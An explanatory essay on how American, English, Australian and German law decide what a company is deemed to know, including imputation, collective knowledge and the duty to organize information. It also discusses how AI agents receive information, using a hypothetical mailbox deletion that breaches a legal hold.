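# What an organization is deemed to know and what its AI agents must be told

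## What does it mean for a company to know something?

In law, corporate knowledge means the facts that a court treats a company as knowing. A company has no mind, so courts construct its knowledge from what its directors, employees and outside representatives know, and sometimes from what they could have found out. The result can differ a good deal from what the people who acted had in mind. Companies now hand tasks to AI agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools. An AI agent works only from the information that a person or program has given it. A court may therefore treat a company as knowing a fact that its AI agent never had.

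Many legal rules attach consequences to knowledge. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) lists false claims, mail and wire fraud, securities fraud, money laundering and tax fraud among the crimes that require a defendant to have acted knowingly. Outside criminal law, a buyer who knows of someone else's claim on a property may take the property subject to that claim. The time limit for bringing some lawsuits depends on when the claimant learned of the injury. Other rules create a duty to act. Under European data-protection law, a company that becomes aware of a breach of personal data generally has 72 hours to report it. In the United States, a company that can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must preserve the documents that bear on it.

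Having information is not the same as knowing something. Diamantis illustrates the difference with small change: a person who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has everything needed to work out whether the total reaches five dollars, but does not know the answer until doing the sum. (It is $4.94.) Lawyers use several terms for the ways in which a company can count as knowing:

- Actual knowledge is awareness of a fact by a particular mind.
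- Imputed knowledge is what an agent knows, within the scope of the agent's duties, and the law treats as known to the person or organization the agent acts for.
- Collective knowledge is the sum of what several employees know, treated as the company's knowledge though no one of them knew it all.
- Constructive knowledge, or constructive notice, is knowledge that the law ascribes to a company because a reasonable search or inquiry would have revealed the fact.

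### The imputation rule

Imputation belongs to the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency, in section 1.01, as a relationship of trust in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. Employees, company officers, brokers and lawyers can all be agents. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its Restatements do not bind courts, but American courts often follow them.

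The main rule is in section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) quotes its central clause, under which a principal has notice of a fact that an agent "knows or has reason to know" if knowledge of the fact is material to the agent's duties. In the case it reports, a manufacturer of roof shingles had printed its terms of sale, including an arbitration clause, on the wrapping. Roofers opened the packages, and the court held the homeowners who had hired them to the terms.

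*When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003), an essay by the Restatement's lead drafter, illustrates the rule. Isabella, an art collector, hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns that a third person, Maisie, has an unrecorded lien on the land (a right to have a debt paid out of it). Bernard buys the land without telling Isabella. She now holds it subject to Maisie's lien, as if she had known about the lien herself.

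To reach that result, a court first asks what the agent knew. "Reason to know" covers inferences that a person ought to draw from facts they already have. An estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building's foundations has reason to know of termites, even if the agent declines to look further. DeMott distinguishes this from what an agent "should know" because a proper inspection would have revealed it. If the estate agent never visits the building, there is no knowledge to impute, although the seller may still be liable for failing in a duty to inspect. Courts also do not impute a fact that the agent has forgotten by the time of the transaction, though some presume that an agent remembers what he or she learned recently.

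The court then asks whether the fact mattered to the agent's job. In *Huston v. Procter & Gamble Paper Products Corp*, Judge Smith (2009) considered whether the company knew of sexual harassment because two of its supervisors did. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an employee's knowledge counted as the company's if the employee was senior enough for it to matter to general managerial duties, or had a job that specifically involved dealing with harassment. The two supervisors met neither condition, so their knowledge did not count as the company's. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR quotes the opinion as saying that the company employed them to "keep the machines working".

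Where the agent learned the fact usually matters much less, at least in the United States. *Fairfield Savings Bank v. Chase*, an 1881 Maine case, concerned a bank trustee who knew that a landowner had already deeded some land away and later, as a lawyer, drew up a mortgage of the same land to the bank. The court held that knowledge an agent acquired before the job could count as the bank's if it was present to the agent's mind and material to the transaction, and if the agent was free to disclose it and had no personal interest in concealing it. The trustee also had to be acting for the bank when he drew up the mortgage; copying it out as a clerk would not have been enough. English courts have given more weight to the source. DeMott recounts an 1884 decision in which a company secretary learned at a relative's funeral of a claim on the company's shares, and the court refused to treat the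 company as knowing of it.

The rule does not require that the agent told anyone. In *Kirschner v. KPMG LLP*, a 2010 decision of New York's highest court, Judge Read described communication between agent and principal as a legal presumption that applies regardless of how likely communication was in the particular case. A company therefore cannot avoid the presumption by proving that the agent never passed the information on.

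### Exceptions to the rule

Under Section 5.03, a principal is not deemed to know information that its agent must keep confidential for someone else. If a lawyer learns a secret from one client, the lawyer's other clients are not deemed to know it. DeMott also cites a North Carolina case in which the court refused to impute to an employer what a company doctor had learned from patients on the staff.

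The exception in section 5.04 for an agent who acts against the principal has produced far more litigation. An early example is *Innerarity v. Merchants' National Bank*, an 1885 Massachusetts case about a bank director who borrowed $43,000 from his own bank against a cargo of sugar that he had no right to pledge. The director knew of the fraud, but he was acting against the bank in this transaction. The court held that it would be "a presumption too violent for belief" to assume that he had told his fellow directors about it.

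Modern courts keep the exception narrow. *Kirschner* arose from the collapse of the brokerage firm Refco, whose executives had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars of bad debt. The court confined the exception to cases such as theft, looting and embezzlement, in which the company is the victim. If executives deceive outsiders for the company's benefit, the company is deemed to know what they know, even if they also hope to enrich themselves. Likewise, Isabella is deemed to know about the lien if Bernard kept quiet for fear of losing a commission, but not if the seller bribed him.

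Even a thoroughly disloyal agent's knowledge can count against the company when an innocent outsider has relied on that agent. The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction updated in August 2026, allows liability where the plaintiff dealt with the agent in good faith or where the company knowingly benefited from what the agent did. Willamette Law Online's *In re ChinaCast Educ. Corp. Sec. Litig* (2015) summarizes the same court's decision that a company could not use that exception against investors misled by its chief executive, who had also embezzled millions from the company.

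### Why the rule is strict, and why it runs one way

An older justification for imputation is that agent and principal are legally one person. Another is that agents have a duty to report what they learn and presumably do so. DeMott finds both incomplete, since courts impute knowledge even when the agent demonstrably said nothing, and even when the principal had asked not to hear. She justifies imputation by the principal's control, since the principal chooses the agent, sets the pay and decides how information travels. Without imputation, a principal could arrange to stay ignorant of bad news, keep the profit when a deal went well and disown the agent when it did not. She thinks the argument is at least as strong for organizations, whose managers might otherwise confine awkward facts to employees who never deal with outsiders. But imputation can also count against a principal who did everything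 reasonable to stay informed.

This rule treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, but generally not the reverse. If Isabella knows that a painting is a forgery and Bernard, believing it genuine, sells it for her, Bernard is not a party to the fraud. Isabella may well be, because she used an innocent person as her instrument. DeMott notes some exceptions under regulatory statutes. One federal court, for example, was willing to treat a debt collector as knowing what the creditor knew and had failed to pass on. Ordinarily, though, a company can know something that the person acting for it does not know, in law or in fact.

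### How an AI agent receives information

In computing, "agent" has a different meaning. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that take a goal, draw up a plan and carry it out with tools such as search engines and spreadsheets, under limited human supervision. They are not legal agents. Kolt quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though some scholars dispute this.

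The core of an AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. At each step, the model can take into account only what fits in its context window. The window typically holds standing instructions from the organization that runs the system, the user's request, and a record of the work so far. The model produces either a reply or a command to a tool, such as "list all mailboxes older than a year". Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the context window, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

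The model also carries general knowledge from its training. That may include a great deal about lawsuits and document retention, but it will not include what one company's lawyers decided last March. Such a fact has to enter the context window, either because somebody writes it into the instructions or the request or because a tool returns it. Many systems also use retrieval, in which software searches the organization's documents and places the results in the context window. Retrieval can supply only material that the search covers, the system has permission to open and the query matches. An AI agent starting a new task lacks the knowledge a person picks up in passing over years in an office, unless the software has saved notes from earlier work and loads them again.

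### An example: the preservation order

In a hypothetical case, a customer threatens in March to sue a pump manufacturer over a batch of failed pumps. The manufacturer's general counsel, its chief in-house lawyer, issues a preservation order that forbids anyone to delete the email of five named engineers until the legal department lifts the order. Two of the five have already left the company. The legal department records the order in its own case-management system and sends copies to the three who remain.

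In June, an IT manager who has never heard of the dispute asks the company's AI agent for IT to free up storage by clearing out old mailboxes. The agent's context window contains that request, a retention policy that allows a former employee's mail to be deleted after twelve months, and a list of mailboxes with names, leaving dates and sizes. Forty mailboxes qualify. Two belong to the departed engineers, but nothing on the list distinguishes them from the rest. The agent deletes all forty and reports how much space it recovered.

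Under the imputation rule, the company knew about the order because the general counsel had actual knowledge of it and handling threatened lawsuits is part of that job. Neither exception applies, since the general counsel was acting for the company and owed confidentiality to the company itself. A court would not need to combine the knowledge of several employees or ask what a search would have found. The company would be deemed to know even though the IT manager was unaware of the order and it never reached the AI agent. The company therefore could not plead that it was unaware of the dispute. Imputation does not show that the company meant to destroy evidence, which a court would examine separately in deciding on a penalty.

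The order is an example of constraint-relevant context, which is the facts and rules that decide whether an agent's next action is permitted. Here it consists of the order's existence, the names it covers, the ban on deletion and the fact that the legal department has not lifted it. The AI agent needs other context, the list of mailboxes and the deletion command, to do the work at all. If the list were missing, the job would stop and somebody would notice, but the job runs to completion when the agent doesn't know about the order. A cautious system might still have asked whether any legal hold applied, but nothing in the request or the policy prompted the question. The company may well discover the loss only when the customer's lawyers ask for the two engineers' email.

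## When do courts add together what different employees know?

The pump manufacturer's general counsel knew everything that mattered about the preservation order, but often no single person knows all the relevant facts. One employee may know that a customer is about to sue while another knows which mailboxes are due for deletion, and neither has any reason to call the other. The ordinary imputation rule treats the company as knowing each of those facts. It is much less settled whether a court may combine them and treat the company as knowing something that nobody in it had worked out. American lawyers call this approach the collective knowledge doctrine. Some courts have used it to show that a company knew of a regulatory duty, or of the circumstances that triggered one, but they have been very reluctant to use it to show that a company lied.

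### The Bank of New England case

Federal law in the 1980s required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. A bank committed a felony if it willfully failed to report as part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, the leading opinion on collective knowledge (Bownes, 1987), arose from a prosecution over withdrawals by one customer, James McDonough. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, McDonough handed a teller two to four checks made out to cash, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a lump sum. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

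The bank argued that several checks meant several transactions, each below the threshold. Bownes rejected this because the regulation defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash, however many checks the customer used. The remaining issue was willfulness, which required the government to prove that the bank knew about the reporting requirement and specifically intended to violate it.

The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that the bank knew its legal duty to report. Under ordinary imputation, if any employee knew, in the course of the job, that withdrawals on multiple checks required a report, the bank knew it too. The jury could also treat the bank "as an institution" that knew the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their work. If employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all, even if no single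 employee did.

The bank acted willfully if one of its employees did, or if its failure to file resulted from "some flagrant organizational indifference". To decide whether the bank had been indifferent, the jurors were to consider what it had done to inform its staff of the law and check that they followed it, how it had responded to warnings, and whether it carried out its own policies. Adding together what A, B and C knew was never enough for a conviction, because the jury also had to find willfulness in one of these two ways.

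On appeal the bank objected that the knowledge instruction invited the jury to convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. It argued that when two parts of a company each know a different half of something, it is a mistake to conclude that the company knows the whole. Bownes answered that corporations divide their operations and knowledge into small components, and that a corporation knows the sum of what its components know. He held that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" for a company organized that way. This does not fully answer the objection, because information can fail to travel through carelessness as well as by design. The separate requirement of willfulness protected a bank that was merely careless.

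It is doubtful that aggregation decided the case. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that head teller Patricia Murphy knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed nothing because he was "a good customer". Head tellers and branch managers were mainly responsible for these reports. A May 1983 memo had told them that transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day were reportable, and a bank auditor had discussed the obligation with both head tellers. In *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, Covington & Burling lawyers Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) conclude from this that the court seemingly relied on Murphy's own state of mind, which ordinary imputation would have attributed to the bank.

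The verdict does not show whether the jury relied on the evidence about Murphy, though. The jury acquitted her of aiding and abetting the failures to report. Wong described a deliberate choice on only one occasion, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. The jurors may have relied on organizational indifference instead. Employees had suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker structuring his withdrawals to avoid a report, and Bownes thought their failure even to inquire could support a finding of indifference.

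Later accounts simplify the facts of the case. Diamantis describes separate tellers cashing the checks and another employee who knew the rule but not the transactions. In a student essay, *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Connor Elliott also says McDonough used different tellers, although he concedes that some of them probably knew they were breaking the rules. Bownes's opinion is clear that a single teller paid out each lump sum and that the head tellers knew both the filing obligations and the nature of the withdrawals. The conviction would be a far stronger precedent for adding together employees' knowledge if nobody at the bank had known both the rule and the transactions.

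### The trucking cases

Bownes took the central passage of the opinion from a decision about sick truck drivers. In 1972 a trucking company had an absenteeism problem at its terminal in Winchester, Virginia. It began sending an "unexcused absence" letter to drivers who called in sick, and relied on word of mouth to explain that a doctor's slip would cancel it. That autumn, the wives of two drivers told the dispatcher that their husbands were ill. Both drivers later called back, worried about the letter, and asked to work after all. One of them, Carlton Brown, had an ear infection and drove 110 miles toward Knoxville before he became too sick to continue.

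In *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc*, the government charged the company with knowingly and willfully permitting ill drivers to drive. Dalton (1974) decided the case on depositions and briefs, without a trial. He held that a corporation cannot plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had all the information that several held between them. The dispatcher knew that both drivers had reported sick, but both had also said they wanted to work. The drivers' union filed a grievance in October, after the first driver's trip and before Brown's. It gave the company notice that drivers were anxious about the letters, so a sick driver's offer to work might not be reliable. Because of this notice, Dalton convicted the company over Brown but acquitted it over the first driver. He imposed a penalty of $100.

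This case is a better example of real aggregation than the bank case, because the conviction depended on combining what the dispatcher heard on the telephone with what the company had learned from the union. But the law made aggregation easy here. The regulation placed a duty on the company itself not to "require or permit" an impaired driver to drive. In statutes of this kind, "willfully" did not require an evil purpose, and plain indifference to the rule was enough.

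Dalton also relied on earlier trucking prosecutions, the oldest from 1951, in which companies had held records that would have exposed the violations. He read those cases as establishing that a company knows of a violation if it had the means to detect it. That is close to constructive notice, which is different from adding together what several people actually knew. The two ideas have been confused ever since, and later courts' main complaint about collective knowledge is that it allows one to be treated as the other.

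### A certificate that nobody knew was false

Nyquist and colleagues ask whether a company has lied in the following case. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied. If a court adds together what the two employees know, the company knew that it had made the statement and also knew the facts that contradicted it.

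A federal appeals court in Washington heard a very similar case in 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired a large contractor, SAIC, to advise it on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. SAIC promised to avoid conflicts of interest and repeatedly certified that it had none. It was also working for two companies on a project to clean up and recycle material from a government nuclear site in Tennessee. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for public money.

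The trial judge told the jury to treat the knowledge of all SAIC's employees as if it had been "added together and combined into one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found sixty false claims and seventeen false statements. The judgment came to about $6.5 million, including penalties and the tripled damages that the Act requires.

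In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Tatel (2010) set aside the judgment on the false claims and ordered a new trial. Congress had defined "knowingly" in the Act to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. It wanted the definition to cover executives who insulate themselves from bad news, but not honest mistakes or mere negligence. Under the pool instruction, a jury could find against SAIC even if nobody there knew about both the Commission's contract and the conflicting work, and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Tatel called this a "loose constructive knowledge" that the Act did not allow.

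The government relied on the bank case, but Tatel distinguished it on two grounds. First, proof of intent in that case had depended on the wrongful intent of specific employees, whereas the SAIC jury could establish the guilty state of mind itself by combining what different employees knew. Second, Bownes had approved aggregation to stop companies from escaping liability by dividing knowledge among their employees. The False Claims Act already deals with that problem, because a plaintiff may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if a contractor's structure prevented it from learning the facts that made its claims false. If the plaintiff can't prove either, the contractor is not liable.

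SAIC could still be found liable. Tatel thought there was enough evidence for a new jury to find that particular employees knew about both the conflict rules and the other clients, or that the company had been reckless in the systems it used. He also upheld the breach of contract verdict, for which the jury had awarded $78. The same facts, scattered among employees, could therefore support a contract claim without proving a knowing falsehood.

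The same reasoning applies when an AI agent prepares the certificate. Suppose the agent fills in the form from the contracts department's files but cannot search the system that holds the record of the conflict. Under Tatel's approach, that gap alone would not make the certificate knowingly false. The company would face more legal risk if it had set up this process in reckless disregard of whether such certificates were true.

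### Securities fraud

Investors who sue a company for fraud face a similar obstacle. They must allege facts that support a strong inference of scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. In *Teamsters v. Dynex Capital* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that the facts must support this inference about "someone whose intent could be imputed to the corporation". That is usually the person who made the misleading statement or an officer involved in issuing it. Investors do not always have to name that person.

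In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), the Second Circuit applied this rule to a case about a surgical gown that its makers had advertised as meeting the highest standard of protection. Three employees, including the president of one company's healthcare division, had testified in another lawsuit that the gown's test failures were well known internally. The court accepted that those three knew, but it dismissed the investors' claim because the complaint supplied "no connective tissue" between the three employees and the statements to shareholders. The employees had warned of the failures, which counted against any intent on their part to deceive, and the complaint did not adequately allege that senior officers had received the warnings and ignored them. The court also rejected the investors' argument that management must have known about the failures because the gown was a key product.

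In the other lawsuit, however, a California jury found that the same companies had intentionally misled their customers about the gown. The Second Circuit did not treat that verdict as binding, because the people whose state of mind matters in a consumer case may not be the people whose state of mind matters in a securities case. Proof that a company intended to mislead its customers therefore does not establish that it intended to mislead its investors.

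The court left open that, in exceedingly rare cases, a statement may be so "dramatic" that a court can infer corporate fraud without identifying who knew it was false. The phrase comes from an opinion by Judge Posner, who imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Officials who knew the claim was false would almost certainly have approved it. The court would still be inferring that at least one person had a guilty mind, rather than creating one by combining what innocent employees knew.

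### Adding knowledge and adding intent

Most of these decisions are consistent if we distinguish knowledge from intent. In the certificate example, a court can say that the company knew it had certified that there was no conflict and knew of facts showing that there was one. Under collective intent, the court would also infer that the company meant to deceive, even though neither A nor B did. Nyquist and colleagues find that courts have generally refused to make that inference. They quote *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's*, a 1988 New York decision in which the court accepted that a company may be charged with its employees' collective knowledge but denied that it could have a culpable state of mind "possessed by no single employee".

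The distinction also helps explain a disagreement about how widely courts accept the doctrine. Elliott writes that most federal appeals courts have adopted it, while Diamantis writes that most are unfriendly to it. Both agree that it seldom decides a case. A court can endorse the doctrine in general terms and still decline to rest a conviction on it.

A prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) for violating pipeline safety rules tested whether the intent of different employees can be combined. According to Nyquist and colleagues, the prosecutor told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could charge PG&E with knowing and willful violations based on "the actions of all of its employees". PG&E asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever combined employees' intent in this way. The court refused in 2015, applying a standard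 that strongly favors upholding an indictment. It stressed that the instruction did not invite jurors to construct intent from facts that were innocent in themselves. Employees who knew of a duty and disregarded it might together show that the company had willfully violated it.

Some commentators took this to mean that courts had begun to accept collective intent. But at trial the following year, the judge told the jury that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. The earlier ruling also drew on the trucking cases, in which the law placed an affirmative duty on the company, plain indifference could count as willfulness, and the facts suggested deliberate disregard of the rule. Few fraud prosecutions have all three features.

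### English and Australian courts

English judges faced the same problem much earlier, in cases with one principal and one agent. In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), the owner of a house knew that there was a brothel next door, but his agent did not, and the agent assured a prospective tenant that there was nothing objectionable about the house. When the tenant backed out and pleaded fraud, a majority of the court rejected the plea because the owner had said nothing to the tenant and the agent had believed his own assurance.

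The Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), where an agent made reassuring statements about a bungalow. The owner knew that it had suffered from subsidence, but the agent did not. The trial judge, Devlin, had reasoned that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. The outcome would have been different if the owner had kept the agent ignorant so that the agent would mislead the buyer.

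Neither case prevents a court from attributing one guilty person's knowledge to a large organization. In *Bank of India v Morris* (2005), which arose from the collapse of another bank, BCCI, the Court of Appeal held that Bank of India had knowingly been a party to BCCI's fraudulent trading because a senior manager who handled the transactions had turned a blind eye to their purpose. The judges did not require the board to have known as well, because the manager alone knew enough, unlike the owner or the agent in the earlier cases.

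Australia's High Court seemed more willing to combine what different officers knew in *Krakowski v Eurolynx Properties* (1995). The buyers of a shop had not been told about a side agreement with its tenant that made the lease look more valuable than it was. The court said that a company cannot escape responsibility by dividing a single transaction among several officers, and that what each of them knows counts. In *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016), however, the Full Federal Court refused to find the bank's conduct unconscionable by combining what two of its officers knew, when neither had behaved unconscionably. So in Australia, too, the answer depends on whether a court is establishing what a company knew or condemning it for a state of mind that none of its people had.

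### The Justice Department's position

In the United States, how much the doctrine matters also depends on which cases prosecutors choose to bring. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that enforcement of the foreign bribery statute should concentrate on misconduct by individuals and not on "collective knowledge theories". In guidelines issued the day before, the department had told prosecutors not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures".

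That December, Galeotti and the Deputy Attorney General, Todd Blanche, went further. As Nyquist and colleagues report, both said prosecutors should generally seek to resolve a criminal case against a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct can fairly be imputed to the company. Galeotti acknowledged there might be exceptions.

This policy guides which cases to bring and does not change the law. It does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could reverse it while earlier conduct can still be prosecuted. Nyquist and colleagues, whose firm advises companies, expect it to make little difference in practice because the doctrine was already narrow. They still warn clients not to appear to benefit from internal silos, which prosecutors may regard as intentional. Investigators who start with knowledge scattered among employees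 can also still find evidence against one person.

### Should the same rule apply to every company?

Diamantis thinks both available rules give companies bad incentives. If prosecutors must find one employee who knew all the relevant facts, a company is safer when information stays dispersed. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a company is held responsible for everything any employee knows, so it will overspend on gathering that information. One court warned that imputing every bit of knowledge to the company, from the chief executive's to the newest recruit's, would "likely paralyze a corporation". Neither rule takes account of the company's size, its line of business, or how much harm its ignorance could do.

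He also argues that adding facts together accomplishes less than courts think. Suppose a teller at one branch knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, a teller at another branch knows that the same person withdrew $5,500 there, and a compliance officer knows that the reporting threshold is $10,000. Somebody still has to work out that a report is due by matching the customer and adding the withdrawals. A court that treats the bank as knowing that a report is due has attributed to it both the employees' knowledge and this inference. Without some limit, a company would count as knowing everything that follows from what its employees know, which no person or organization could know.

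Diamantis proposes to set the limit by what he calls inferential distance. A company would know whatever its employees know in the course of their work, together with any conclusion that is not too distant from those facts. Two things determine the distance:

- Effort is what it would cost this particular company to design and run a system that gathers the facts and puts an employee in a position to draw the conclusion. More effort makes the conclusion more distant.
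- Obviousness is the share of comparable companies whose systems could draw a similar conclusion. A larger share makes it less distant.

Under this test, the bank in the example of the two withdrawals knew that it had to file if nearly every bank of its size runs software that totals each customer's withdrawals across branches every day, and installing it would be cheap. The bank did not know if the records were on paper in different cities and no comparable bank reconciled them within the fifteen days. Expert witnesses would testify about the costs and industry practice. To keep the test from becoming a negligence standard, Diamantis would require that a large majority of comparable companies could have drawn the conclusion with relatively little effort. He leaves the exact cutoff to policymakers.

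The test draws finer distinctions than a rule that counts everything or nothing, but it has weaknesses. The effort needed to reach a conclusion depends partly on the systems a company already has, and Diamantis accepts that a company with unsophisticated compliance systems would have to work harder. Its past neglect would then count in its favor, unless its peers' practice outweighed it. Peer practice is also a poor guide when a whole industry is careless. Diamantis answers that regulators can push an industry toward better systems, which would make more conclusions obvious, but that helps only in later cases. Tatel's objection also applies. Where a legislature has required actual knowledge or recklessness, a company might still lose without proof of either because its systems were worse than its competitors'.

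Other scholars would look for fault more directly. Hagemann and Grinstein argued in 1997 that the bank case and its predecessors implicitly required wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact one suspects, before a court could combine employees' knowledge. Elliott finds this hard to apply to a company as a whole, because the employees have the pieces of knowledge and the company has merely failed to assemble them. He would ask whether the company had built a system that could take in the information the law required it to act on. In his example, an employee of a tax preparation firm innocently files a false return while the colleague who knows the truth is out sick. An unlimited collective knowledge rule could convict the firm, but under Elliott's test it would not be convicted if the lapse departed from both its policies and its usual practice.

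Elliott's question resembles the "flagrant organizational indifference" instruction in the bank case, since both focus on how the company handled information. Under Elliott's approach, a court judges the company's system for handling information, while under Diamantis's it judges whether the company could have reached a particular conclusion. Diamantis's test is more sensitive to technology. Writing in 2019, he expected automation and artificial intelligence to make compliance much cheaper. Under his test, that would steadily expand what companies are deemed to know, even if their employees knew no more than before.

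## Must an organization get what it knows to the person who acts?

Elliott and Diamantis would both judge a company partly by its systems for handling information. German courts have done something similar since the 1990s, and they come close to requiring an organization to get important facts to the employee who needs them. American law has no such general rule, but two specialized rules resemble it. Prosecutors must find out what their colleagues and the police know, and company directors must try to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board's attention. Judges made these rules with human staff in mind, and the consequences of breaking them are often milder than the word "duty" suggests.

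### Germany's duty to organize knowledge

Under Section 166 of the German Civil Code, what a representative knows counts against the principal only if the representative took part in the transaction. Linke (2021) points out in *Digitale Wissensorganisation*, a doctoral thesis on how the law attributes knowledge, that this rule would favor large organizations over individuals, because a large organization's knowledge is split among many employees.

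The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, at first dealt with the problem case by case. In two decisions published in 1989, it held that when one branch of a bank made a contract, the bank was deemed to know what an employee at another branch knew, because the matters were closely connected and the branches could readily have shared the information. In December 1989, in a case about a slaughterhouse, it began to develop a general rule. It reasoned that someone who deals with an organization should not be worse off than someone who deals with a single person, and that organizations typically keep certain kinds of knowledge in their files. In 1992 it added that a company may not use or ignore its files as it pleases.

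These ideas came together in the judgment of 2 February 1996 (V ZR 239/94), which concerned contaminated land. The court held that an organization that does business with others must organize its internal communication properly. It compared this to the duty of people who open up an area of activity to others and must then keep its dangers under control. Schellenberg (2023), in *Neue Lösungsansätze zur Wissenszurechnung im Konzern vor dem Hintergrund moderner Informationssysteme*, divides the duty to organize knowledge into three parts:

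- **Store.** The organization must record information that is likely to matter legally later on. Courts judge the likelihood as it appeared at the time, without hindsight, and it also determines how long the organization must keep the record.
- **Pass on.** If the people who have the information can see that it matters to others in the organization, it must actually reach those others.
- **Look up.** If a person about to act can see that important information exists elsewhere in the organization, that person must ask for it. There must be a specific reason to ask, and courts weigh the importance of the occasion against the difficulty of the search.

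Suppose a surveyor at a property company finds solvent in the soil of a building plot, and ten years later a sales clerk who has never heard about the solvent sells the plot. Anyone could have foreseen that the solvent would matter in a sale, so the company should have kept a record for as long as it owned the land. The clerk had an obvious reason to check the file on the plot, and checking would have taken a few minutes. A German court would treat the company as having known about the solvent. A seller that fraudulently conceals a defect cannot rely on a contract clause saying that the buyer takes the land as it is.

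The result would be the same if the surveyor had thrown the notes away. Linke uses this kind of case to show that the court imputes what someone in the organization once knew and not, as the rule is commonly misread, the contents of the files as such. The practice of keeping files explains why that is fair. If the court imputed only what was in the files, a company could escape by keeping none. Deleting a record too early does not help the company either. Conversely, Schellenberg cites a decision published in 2015 for the point that archived papers are not enough unless the person acting also had a reason to consult them.

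The court also set a general limit, because imputed knowledge must not become a fiction that burdens organizations far beyond what any human could manage. The person acting must have had a real possibility of getting the information from memory, storage or other people, and an occasion to do so.

German law is stricter here than the American imputation rule, which generally doesn't count what an agent has forgotten. Under German law, the surveyor's forgetting doesn't excuse the company if the company should have written the fact down.

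### Why an organization should be no worse to deal with than one person

The best known and most disputed justification for the duty compares the organization with a single person. A sole trader who found solvent in the soil would know about it when selling the land. The buyer should not be worse off merely because the seller has divided the work between a surveyor and a clerk. Schellenberg notes that the argument also limits the duty, since the buyer should not end up better off than with a sole trader.

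Linke identifies two further arguments in the case law. The first is that the organization creates the risk that knowledge will be split up, can control that risk, and has staff whom outsiders reasonably expect to talk to each other. The second is that an organization that profits from dividing its work should also bear the disadvantages.

Critics reply that a firm and a sole trader are not really comparable. Division of labor adds to an organization's knowledge as well as splitting it up, and no sole trader could have learned everything that a large bank knows. Customers also benefit, because large firms can offer better or cheaper services. Other critics object that the judges had no statute to support such a rule, since section 166 clearly does not go this far. Linke accepts that the courts went beyond the statute but considers this a legitimate development of the law. He also concedes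 that the comparison with one person cannot settle how much an organization must know. He thinks it explains why the courts acted, and that the other two arguments determine how far the rule should go.

That seems right, because the comparison gives no clear answer in the hard cases. A sole trader may well forget a soil test after ten years, so a buyer is arguably better off dealing with a company that had to record it. The court's limit on superhuman knowledge reduces this difference but does not remove it.

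### What happens if a company neglects the duty

In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice classified the duty as an *Obliegenheit*, something a party must do to protect its own legal position. For example, a policyholder must report an accident promptly. The insurer cannot sue a policyholder who fails to report, but it may be able to refuse to pay. Similarly, the buyer of the contaminated plot cannot claim damages for the company's failure to get the surveyor's notes to the clerk. The buyer sues over the contaminated land, and the company cannot argue in its defense that it did not know.

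Strictly speaking, the organization therefore owes the duty to nobody, though the people who deal with the organization benefit from it. The acting employee has no right to the information either. The court made clear in October 2000 that it imputes the knowledge to the organization and not to the person who acted for it, so the clerk in the example remains innocent.

Linke stresses that the rule allocates risk rather than punishing fault, so a company cannot escape it by showing that it trained the surveyor well. Several other scholars understandably read the case law as liability for fault, because a court has to ask what the company could reasonably have stored, passed on and looked up. But these questions concern how important the information was and how easily the company could get at it, and nobody has to prove that a manager was careless.

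In principle, the duty also stops at the boundary of the legal entity. A parent company and its subsidiary are separate legal persons, even if they share a building and a logo. Schellenberg reports that courts and scholars are more willing to attribute a subsidiary's knowledge to its parent than the reverse, because the parent can usually demand information from the subsidiary, while the subsidiary cannot demand it from the parent. Companies can weaken this separation by their own conduct. For example, if an insurance group's standard terms ask customers to agree to a shared database, customers may reasonably expect each company in the group to consult it.

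### Two cases in which the duty did not apply

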